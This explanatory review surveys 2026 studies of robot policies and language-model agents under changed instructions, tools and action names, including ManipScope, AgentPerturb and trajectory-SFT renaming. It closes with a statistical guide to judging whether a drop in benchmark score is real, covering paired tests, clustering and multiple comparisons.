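*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot policies choose a different object when the instruction names a different one. The twelve policies were trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each of ten scenes contained several objects that the robot could pick up. From the same starting state, the researchers ran the policy once for each object, naming a different target each time. They counted the first object the policy moved at least 5 cm as its choice. The policy passed that state only if it chose the right object under every instruction.

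A policy that picks the same object whatever the instruction will get one instruction right in each state, but it can never pass, because passing a state requires getting every instruction right. A policy that picked at random would pass one state in four when there are two objects and one in 27 when there are three. Averaged over the ten scenes, it would pass 16% of states.

Two of the policies don't give a fair measure of instruction following, because one receives task names instead of instructions and the other could barely do its training tasks. The other ten passed 39 of 1,000 states. They did worse than random picking because in 68% of states they moved the same object under every instruction. An agent built on the general-purpose model GPT-6 passed 44 of 50 states, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

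Li and colleagues checked two other explanations for the failures. The policies might have failed because the scenes were new, so the researchers gave new instructions in unmodified training scenes. When told to pick up the blue block, π0.5 moved it first in 15 of 20 runs, but the other five policies tested never did in a combined 100 runs. The policies might also have lacked the necessary skill, but nine of the ten policies could reliably do at least nine of ten related training tasks.

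A simpler explanation may be that the policies never needed the instruction to decide which block to take, because each RoboTwin task with blocks has one fixed goal. In the training tasks the researchers examined, the preferred block was the one handled first in the demonstrations. This preference also distorts ordinary success rates. The policies succeeded 77.0% of the time in a scene where the instruction named the smaller block, which they preferred anyway, and 1.2% of the time in one where it named a block on a plate.

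The test doesn't show whether a policy ignored the instruction or failed to recognise the named object. But choosing the target was clearly a large part of the problem. When a separate vision-language agent chose the target and one of the policies handled the movement, the pair passed 7, 6 and 3 out of 10 states in three scenes where the policy alone had passed none.

In a smaller experiment on LIBERO's Object suite, Li and colleagues found that two policies followed a changed instruction in at least 99% of runs when the choice was between two positions where targets had stood in training. With other positions, one policy followed it in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. The policies evidently used the instruction to choose between learned movements but could seldom produce a new movement to fit it, so it can be too simple to say that a policy ignores the instruction. Their difficulty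 with new movements may be why replacing the target was so damaging in the earlier LIBERO tests.

### Demonstrations against reasoning

In November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues compared two robot policies in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. One was π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations of every LIBERO task. The other was a general-purpose reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, which they trained on LIBERO by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, using a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

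The reasoning model receives the camera images and the arm's position, writes out its reasoning, and outputs the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there. This cycle repeats about twenty times per task. The model's success rate on LIBERO was 1.6% before this training and 74.4% afterwards.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 96.9% | 74.4% |
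| LIBERO-Plus, all seven kinds of change | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, object positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

π0.5 scored much higher than the reasoning model on unchanged tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees, π0.5 lost 11.2 points and the reasoning model lost 12.2, or 12% and 16% of their scores on unchanged tasks. Restyling the objects also lowered the reasoning model's score much more than π0.5's. On these results, π0.5 is the better choice for a buyer who wants a robot to do a fixed set of jobs with some variation in lighting and appearance.

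The order reverses when the robot has to move differently, with π0.5 doing worse than the reasoning model. When positions were swapped, π0.5 lost 76 points and the reasoning model lost 17. On a new task in a familiar scene, π0.5 almost never succeeded, while the reasoning model again lost 17 points.

Rewording the instructions lowered the scores of the reasoning model and π0.5 by 1.1 points each, but π0.5's score on reworded instructions is not evidence that its actions depended on them. The reasoning model's actions must have depended on its instructions, because it did most of the new tasks it was given.

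#### An instruction that didn't change

Tang and colleagues took π0.5's LIBERO score from Physical Intelligence and its scores on the altered tasks from two earlier papers, rather than running the model themselves. This matters most for the 0.75%, because of a problem that Singh and Kanjilal describe in LIBERO-PRO's software. The usual way of running the benchmark takes the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same when the benchmark changes the task. The robot therefore receives the old instruction but is scored on the new goal, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would fail.

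Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores were affected. They cite an independent rerun of π0.5, posted in an online discussion, in which it succeeded on 4% of new tasks with the old instructions and 26% with the correct ones. If 26% is right, π0.5's success rate was still less than half the reasoning model's, but its instructions affected its behaviour more than one would infer from the 0.75% score.

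The swapped-position test is a safer comparison because the instruction is supposed to stay the same. In the rerun, π0.5 scored 27% on it, not far from the 20.8% that Tang and colleagues used. It also still scored 96% on the rewording test when it actually received the reworded instructions.

#### Is reasoning responsible?

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. Their model does rely on reasoning, since its success on LIBERO falls from 74.4% to 21.9% at a setting that makes it reason less before each move. But the two policies also differ in size, starting network and training method, so the comparison can't show which difference made one more adaptable.

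Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, RageVLA, is evidence that reasoning is not necessary. It has only 0.21 billion parameters, learns by imitation and does not reason in words. On LIBERO-PRO it scored 59% with positions swapped and 52% on new tasks, close to the reasoning model's scores. The researchers had rearranged LIBERO's demonstrations by computer, placing objects at random and adjusting the recorded movements to fit. They also gave the policy a list of the objects in view and their positions, which a separate network computed from the camera image.

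Random placement can produce swapped layouts, so RageVLA had trained on this kind of change, and its score is weaker evidence of general skill than the reasoning model's. The score still suggests that imitation itself did not limit π0.5's performance. Fifty demonstrations in almost the same layout do little to teach a policy where to look.

Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA uses the positions it receives. They left the camera images unchanged but gave each object on the list another object's position. In LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This large drop is reassuring because a policy that replayed memorised movements would have kept succeeding.

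### What had improved by late 2026

The best scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a lot since the benchmark appeared. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, which scored highest overall among the original models, with π0.5 and two policies from 2026, ΔWAM and the policy from *Flex-π* (2026). None of the four had trained on the benchmark's variants.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | ΔWAM | Flex-π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
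| Camera | 56.4% | 75.4% | 60.9% | 91.6% |
| Starting pose | 31.9% | 77.5% | 96.2% | 70.1% |
| Wording | 79.5% | 85.6% | 91.2% | 83.3% |
| Light | 88.7% | 96.9% | 86.8% | 98.0% |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 97.4% |
| Noise | 75.8% | 89.7% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Layout | 74.2% | 85.7% | 58.4% | 86.4% |
| Overall | 69.6% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

Changes in lighting, background and image noise now cause the best policies little trouble. Changes in camera angle and starting pose, the two major weaknesses of 2025, have also become much less damaging, but no single policy yet handles both well. Flex-π handles a moved camera better than a new starting pose. ΔWAM handles a new starting pose better than a moved camera, and it also does badly when the layout changes. ΔWAM's overall score of 87.8% looks too high, since weighting its seven scores by the number of variants of each kind gives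 about 83%.

These scores are also near the top of the range. *Leap-VLA* (November 2026) reports that its policy scored 69.2% overall, with 80.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% on the hardest.

LIBERO-Plus also had a fault in its instructions. *Flex-π* reports that the released software appended labels for the camera angle or starting state to instructions that should have stayed the same. *ELMO* (2026) describes the same fault, and both remove the extra text before testing. Results from the uncorrected software may therefore combine the effects of a moved camera and an altered instruction, which would matter most for a policy that relies on its instructions.

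Progress on changes that require a different movement has been much less even. The policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds on 98.4% of unchanged LIBERO tasks and 96.8% with reworded instructions, but only 8.8% when objects move and 5.0% when the task changes, so a recent model still shows the pattern from 2025. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) does better, averaging 45.0% across swapped positions and new tasks, compared with the 11.0% it reports for π0.5. RageVLA and the reasoning model score higher still, but both still fail about 40% of the time or more on tasks that use familiar objects in familiar scenes.

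General-purpose models that reason through a task seem to follow new requests best. In *ManipScope*, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76% of a shared set of 240 trials, compared with 42% for the best robot policy, although the two used different interfaces. The agent is slow, averaging about twelve minutes per trial.

#### Changes to the robot itself

A robot may also have to move differently because its own hardware has changed, for example if a camera is knocked out of position or the arm starts to travel further than its commands specify. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven such changes, each at five levels, without changing the LIBERO tasks. For each condition, they confirmed that either one of the tested models or a controller given information about the fault could solve it.

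Across eight models, average success fell from 93.2% on normal hardware to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% over five levels of increasing change. The highest level is severe, with a camera twisted by 25 degrees and commands that take effect 50% too strongly or too weakly. But the models had already lost about a sixth of their normal score at the middle level. Moving the fixed camera lowered success the most.

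Some of these faults don't show in the camera images. If the arm's movement commands are rotated by a few degrees, for example, the images look the same until the arm moves, and then each movement goes slightly the wrong way. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version given extra training on the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. The extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the camera was moved, but it didn't help when commands were rotated (67.3% before, 66.3% after).

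One of the eleven changes, adding errors to the hand position that the software reports to the policy, had no effect on average success, which stayed at 93%. The models hadn't learned to correct the errors, since OpenVLA-OFT did just as well in one suite when the reported position was entirely wrong. It was evidently finding the arm by sight. But putting a 2 cm error of the same kind into the controller that moves the arm cut success from 96% to 47%.

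A policy can reasonably ignore the reported position, because the cameras supply the same information. But if it ignores its instruction when the scene allows more than one task, it has no other source for which task to do. A tester who finds that a model ignores an input should therefore check whether the model could get the same information elsewhere.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, but Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a small test on a real robot arm in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained policies, including π0.5, to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back 5 cm. π0.5 did both almost perfectly but failed when asked to rotate the banana, although its training had included both the rotation and the banana.

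## Testing language-model agents with altered instructions, records and tools

A language-model agent that does office work receives nearly all its information as text, including the user's instructions, the firm's procedures, records of earlier events and descriptions of what each software tool does. A tester can change any one of these and leave the rest alone. The table shows some possible changes for an agent that estimates how much value an acquisition would create.

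| What the agent receives | Example in this task | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The question and the unit for the answer | Leave out the unit |
| Written procedures | The bank's guide to valuing companies | Add steps from an old edition |
| Carried-over context | Notes from an earlier conversation | Delete a figure |
| Tool descriptions | An explanation of what the file reader can open | State wrongly that it can't open presentations |
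| Tool results | The text of a presentation | Cut it off halfway |
| Names of actions | "search" | Call it "find" |

### One task and three changes

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task of this kind. The company for sale earns $466 million a year. The buyer would pay 4.5 times those earnings, but investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its own earnings. If investors value the acquired earnings at the same rate, the purchase creates (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million in value.

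To test how the agent handled missing information, the researchers deleted the 17.1 from its notes. The agent could still have found the figure in two places in a presentation, or asked the user for it. Instead, it searched the presentation only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the purchase rather than the value it creates. With the original notes, the agent had done the calculation correctly.

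A redundant change would leave the 17.1 in place and add, for example, a discussion of an unrelated deal. An incorrect change might misspell the name of the presentation file. The right answer stays at $5,871.6 million in all three cases, but when the 17.1 is missing, the agent has to find it or ask for it first.

### Ten models, twelve kinds of change

Xu and colleagues applied the three types of change to each of four targets (the request, the procedures, the carried-over context and the tool descriptions), giving twelve kinds of change. One language model picks a suitable change for the task, and a model writes it from examples. A separate model then checks that only the chosen target has changed, that the goal is the same, and that the task still runs and can still be solved. The benchmarks' own automatic tests help where they exist. These checks are weaker evidence that a variant is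 fair than having a person or a program solve it.

The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and is graded with partial credit. Toolathlon's tasks involve several software applications, and each run is graded pass or fail. Every model attempted each task once in its original form and once with each kind of change. The table gives scores on the original tasks, scores on the variants and relative drops for seven of the models.

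| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
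| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |

Across all ten models, the average score fell 15.3 points on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0 (a relative drop of 21.8%), and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4 (a relative drop of 26.4%).

Scores on the original tasks predicted these drops poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much. General capability was not a much better predictor. The three models that scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models, the association between index score and drop was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on that index, but their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%.

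However, 25 tasks are too few to rank the models. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative drop on Toolathlon, but it solved only four tasks in the clean runs (16%). If it had solved three, its relative drop would have been about 41% instead of 55.6%. Kimi-K3 looks almost unaffected on APEX-Agents, but its clean score there was the lowest of the ten models and 28 points below that of the older Kimi-K2.6. All twelve variants of a task are compared with the same clean run, so one lucky or unlucky run shifts the measured effect of every change. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 on Toolathlon is puzzling, because 25 pass-or-fail runs can't produce it.

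The 25 Toolathlon tasks may not be typical either. The benchmark has 79 tasks, and the researchers kept only those whose original version and twelve variants all finished within their computing budget.

### Coping with bad information

These drops mostly measure how well an agent copes with bad information. An agent that overlooks the missing 17.1 may still understand valuation, and a tired analyst could make the same mistake. A false tool description can even penalise an agent for reading carefully. In one variant, a file reader was wrongly described as able to open only certain types of file. An agent that believed this might avoid the tool, while one that ignored the description and used the tool from memory would be unaffected.

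Hunyuan-3-High lost a net four successes in 19 variants with rewritten tool descriptions, compared with one in 23 when a non-existent tool was added and one in 19 when a real tool was removed. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a tool with a false description still works, so it produces no error message that might alert the agent.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on a variant after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry on. Because the researchers selected only failures, they can't tell from these runs how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered.

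### Failed tools, changed formats and reworded requests

The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, by contrast, mostly coped well with failed tools and changed formats. On their robustness ratio, an average relative drop of 21.8% would score 0.78. The ratio is capped at 1, which can make a harmless change look slightly harmful. If chance alone moves an agent's accuracy from 60% to 54% in one test and to 66% in another, the agent scores 0.9 and 1 (capped from 1.1), for an average of 0.95.

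The tool failures were milder than the 20% failure rate suggests. In the published procedure, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, respectively, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time, and the agent meets a fault on about 2% of its calls. Most of these faults are timeouts or explicit error messages, which make the problem obvious.

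The meaning was still easy to recover after the format changes. For example, the label "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. A model trained on a lot of code will have encountered both styles many times.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most recent models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions that often require web searches. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage in a customer-service system because the system allows only a few sensible actions, while on the open web a small misreading can lead to an entirely different search.

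The rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The published procedure filters rewordings for length and stray formatting, but not for meaning.

The two studies can both be right because they tested different problems. A timeout alerts the agent to a problem and a new date format preserves the information, while a false description misleads it without warning. The studies also used different tasks, models and supporting software. A claim that agents are "robust to tool problems" therefore means little unless it specifies which problems.

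An agent can also score well on a perturbation test because it was trained on similar perturbations. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents with ambiguous requests, tool errors and misleading results, then tested them on a benchmark with similar kinds of noise. On its retail tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% after similar training without the noise and 31.1% before either kind of training. The improvement is useful to anyone deploying the agent, but noise of this kind no longer counts as a held-out perturbation.

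### Renaming the actions

A more direct test of narrow learning checks for a specific shortcut. Developers often turn a language model into an agent by training it on trajectories, which are recordings of what a stronger model observed and did while performing tasks. The weaker model is trained to reproduce the stronger model's actions. Its scores usually rise, but it may have learned either what the actions do or only which words to write. If every trajectory from an online shop uses the actions "search" and "click", the model would score the same in that shop either way.

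In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had learned the task or only their training conditions by renaming the actions in 16 environments. In one version of a shopping environment, "search" became "find" and "click" became "press". In another, they became the meaningless "z1" and "z2". The tasks and the effects of the actions stayed the same, and the agent still received a description of what each action did. Software between the agent and the environment replaced the names in everything the agent read, then translated its actions back. If the agent used an old name, the software rejected the action and, in the published examples, gave the new name.

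Several reviewers checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. Some of the synonyms are a little strained, such as "peruse" for "read" and "bag" for "inventory", but the descriptions should make up for that.

*EO-Gym* (2026), a test for agents that analyse satellite data, includes a check that renames tools by changing only the first word, so "compute_vegetation_mask" becomes "derive_vegetation_mask". An agent could recognise the tool from the other words, so passing shows little more than that it doesn't depend on the exact name.

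#### Trained and untrained agents

The largest drops were in the simulated shop, WebShop. AgentLM, a family of agents built on the 2023 model Llama 2, had trained on recordings from WebShop. For comparison, Gu and colleagues used three general-purpose OpenAI models, which they treat as untrained on such recordings.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
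| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |

With the original names, both AgentLM models beat all three OpenAI models. With synonyms, the AgentLM models scored almost nothing, while the OpenAI models' scores changed much less. GPT-5-mini's score also fell sharply when the names were meaningless, so the synonyms give the safer comparison. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) repeated the test on AgentLM-7B with "find" and "press", and the model's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

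AgentLM differs from the OpenAI models in much more than its training on recordings. To isolate the effect of that training, Gu and colleagues trained four newer open models and tested each one before and after. The next table shows how many points the training added for two of the models in three environments. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and SciWorld is one of science experiments.

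| Environment | Model | Gain with original names | Gain with synonyms | Gain with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | 23.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-4B | 33.9 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | 57.4 | 39.0 | 58.9 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

In ALFWorld, the two models lost almost all of their gain from training after the renaming, and Qwen3-8B did worse than it had before training. In SciWorld, they kept between about a quarter and a half of the gain. In WebShop, they kept most of it, so they had learned a good deal about shopping that didn't depend on the names. Training on recordings evidently taught both the task and the interface, in proportions that varied widely between environments.

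Comparing gains also addresses the objection that new names make a task harder for every model. *ALIAS* (2026), which tests models that write formal descriptions of software, found that renaming things in the task descriptions lowered a Qwen model's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen. Memorisation alone therefore may not explain why renaming reduced Claude Opus 4.8's success from 28.3% to 18.2%.

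#### Repeating the old names

The agents' actions suggest that their scores fell after training because they kept using the old command names, rather than because they had become worse at following instructions in general. When synonyms replaced SciWorld's command names, Gemma3-4B used an old name 0.15 times per task before training and 13.2 times afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.01 and 3.7. In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried "go to desk 1", and the software replied that it should use "navigate to", but the agent then tried "go to drawer 1".

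Models without this training almost never used the old names, with one exception. In a database environment, the researchers changed the label on each block of code from "sql" to "query", and Gemma3-4B without the training still wrote the old label 6.9 times per task. The model had probably picked up this habit from ordinary text, where "sql" is the usual label for such code.

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. They listed the old and new names together, ran every task twice with the order reversed, and counted the uses of each. Their measure, called interface reliance, is

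exp(average over tasks of ln[(uses of old names + 1) ÷ (uses of new names + 1)]).

A value of 1 means no overall preference. Suppose an agent uses old names seven times and new names once in one task, and only new names, three times, in another. With one added to each count, the ratios of old to new are 4 and ¼, and the measure is 1. An ordinary average of the ratios would be about 2.1, which would wrongly suggest a preference for the old names.

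In SciWorld, training raised this measure from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. But AgentLM-70B scored 0.93 in WebShop, where it had failed almost completely with new names alone. One possible reason is that a task in which the agent makes no recognisable calls gives a ratio of 1, the same as no preference. Another is that seeing the familiar name beside the new one helps the agent understand it. Either way, this measure can't replace the test in which the old names stop working.

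#### When training creates the shortcut

Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B after each of eight passes through the AgentBench recordings to see when the dependence develops. In a database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones. Later training narrowed the gap. In SciWorld, where the model trained on separate recordings, the gap remained throughout. A developer who stopped training when the score with the original names was highest could therefore unknowingly choose a more brittle agent.

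The researchers suggest that agents learn shortcuts when they have to master many actions from few recordings. SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 recordings, while the database environment in the same collection, where renaming had little effect, has one action and 3,000 recordings. WebShop also fits this explanation, since AgentLM trained on 351 recordings there and the newer models on 3,930. But the number of recordings per action can't be the whole explanation. AgentLM lost roughly 50 points in WebShop, which has two actions. It lost only about 5 to 9 points in an environment for searching a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), although it had trained on just 324 recordings there for seven actions.

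Agent-FLAN, another agent trained on recordings, was designed to avoid depending on a particular format, and renaming often affected it less. But in some environments it scored close to zero even with the original names, so renaming could not lower its score much. In WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with meaningless names.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* presents a more successful remedy, which trains an agent to behave the same way whatever its actions are called. After this training, AgentLM-7B scored 76.0 with the synonyms that had reduced it to 5.5. The training used the original agent as the teacher and needed no new runs in the shop, so the original agent could probably already shop, but only when its actions were called "search" and "click". The retrained agent's reward still fell to zero when those two names were swapped.

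## Deciding whether a drop in score is real

An agent's score can fall on a set of variants by chance, even if the changes made no difference to the agent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing evaluations, a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The choice of tasks is another source of chance, because a different sample of the same kind of task would have given a different score.

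Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two kinds of luck. The score on task i is sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the agent's average over many attempts at that task and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. With n independent tasks, the variance of the overall score is

[Var(x) + average of Var(εᵢ)] ÷ n.

The square root of this is the standard error. The measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true score. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of luck, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the second.

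### Pairing each variant with its original

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, once in their original form and once as variants.

| | Variant solved | Variant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 126 | 34 |
| Original failed | 10 | 30 |

The clean score is 160 out of 200 (80%), and the score on the variants is 136 out of 200 (68%), a drop of 12 percentage points.

A reader who has only the two percentages must treat them as coming from unrelated samples. The standard error of the drop is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200), or 4.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 20.5 points. But a task that is hard in its original form is usually hard as a variant too, and comparing each task with its own variant removes this shared difficulty. Each task scores 1 if the agent solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the variant, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.12,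 the same 12-point drop, but its standard error is only 3.2 points and the 95% interval narrows to between 5.7 and 18.3 points. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra runs.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how easily chance could produce the drop. It excludes the 156 tasks with the same result both times. If the perturbation made no difference, then on each of the other 44 tasks the agent would be equally likely to have succeeded on only the original or only the variant, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 10, in either direction, comes up about four times in 10,000 sets of 44 tosses (p = 0.0004). Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this drop, although the variants may still have been harder than the originals.

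Now suppose there are only 25 tasks, the number AgentPerturb drew from each benchmark. The agent solves four only in their original form and one only as a variant. The drop is again 12 points, but a split at least as uneven as four to one comes up in 12 of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, so p = 0.375. Even if all five tasks had changed in the same direction, p would have been 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this test could not have produced a significant result with so few changed outcomes. A nonsignificant result here doesn't show that the agent is robust either, because the data are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of more than 25 points.

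A tester can work out beforehand how many tasks are enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of δ at the 0.05 threshold, Miller's formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) ÷ δ²,

where Var(d) is the variance of the paired differences. If about 22% of tasks change outcome, as in the larger example, detecting a 12-point drop takes about 110 tasks and detecting a 5-point drop takes about 680.

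### Repeating the runs

In these examples, the agent attempted each task once in each form. If the agent's behavior varies between attempts, several attempts give a better estimate of how often it solves each task. Miller considers a model whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two attempts per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

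Repetition is especially useful when a benchmark is small. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The tester should average the attempts at each task before comparing the original with the variant. Treating five attempts at each of 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results makes the standard error too small. Because the averages are fractions, the simple form of McNemar's test no longer applies, but the tester can still use the standard error of the paired differences.

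Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, reduces the randomness between attempts, but Miller advises against it unless the agent will run at that setting in use. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise choose the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would choose it 40% of the time always gets it wrong. This removes the randomness between attempts but makes scores differ more from question to question. In Miller's example, the variance due to the choice of questions triples.

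Repeated runs can also test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. In a perturbation test, this would mean running the same agent on the original tasks twice and comparing the scores. If they often differ by three points, a three-point drop on the variants could easily be noise.

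### Treating variants of one task as related

Testers often make many variants of each task, because rewriting an old task takes less work than inventing a new one. But an agent that misunderstands a task will probably fail most of its variants, so fifty variants of one task provide much less information than fifty separate tasks.

The standard error can take this into account by treating each original and its variants as a cluster. If d is a paired difference and d̄ is the average difference over all n pairs, then

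clustered standard error = (1 ÷ n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum within the cluster of (d − d̄))²].

Summing the deviations within a cluster before squaring them makes the standard error depend on whether variants of a task fail together. If they do, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If they fail independently, the deviations mostly cancel out.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34. On a mathematics test that asks each question in several languages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62.

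Another method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With 100 original tasks, the tester draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the variants of each task drawn. The tester calculates the drop, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The tester draws whole tasks because drawing individual variants would again treat them as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method for paraphrased questions. It also cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

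### Correcting for many comparisons

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a comparison has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A tester who compares 20 unaffected models with their clean scores should therefore expect one false alarm on average, and has a 64% chance of at least one if the comparisons are independent. Testing ten models on seven kinds of change takes 70 comparisons, which would produce three or four false alarms on average if no change had any effect.

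The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. With 20 comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The correction makes real drops harder to detect, so it helps to decide in advance which few comparisons matter. Someone who tried 70 combinations of model and change and reports the most striking one needs to correct for all 70, unlike someone who planned a single test.

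### Points, relative drops and odds

Which of two agents has the larger drop can depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of the clean score. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% has lost 18 points, or 20% of its clean score, while one that falls from 30% to 20% has lost 10 points, or 33%.

Statistical models often use a third measure, the odds of success, because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. The first agent's odds fall from 9 to about 2.6, which is 29% of what they were. The second agent's fall from 0.43 to 0.25, which is 58%. On this measure, the first agent had the larger drop.

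Reporting the measures together also helps readers catch mistakes. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewritten school mathematics questions, reports that OpenAI's o3 lost 3.36 points on one set and gives its relative drop as 2.68%. A relative drop can't be smaller than the drop in points unless the clean score is above 100%, so the two figures must come from different clean scores.

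### GSM-Symbolic and the claim that models don't reason

The best-known dispute over a drop of this kind is about whether language models reason or only repeat patterns from their training data. Some early tests changed the rules of a familiar task, such as by asking for sums in base eight. There, 15 + 16 is 33 rather than 31, so a model that had only memorised ordinary sums would get it wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2024) used tasks like this. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, and their results were always hard to interpret because most people find base eight harder too.

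In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the details of test questions but kept the rules the same. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 variants, or 50 test sets of 100 questions each. GSM8K is public, so a model might have seen its questions and answers in training, but it was much less likely to have seen the new versions.

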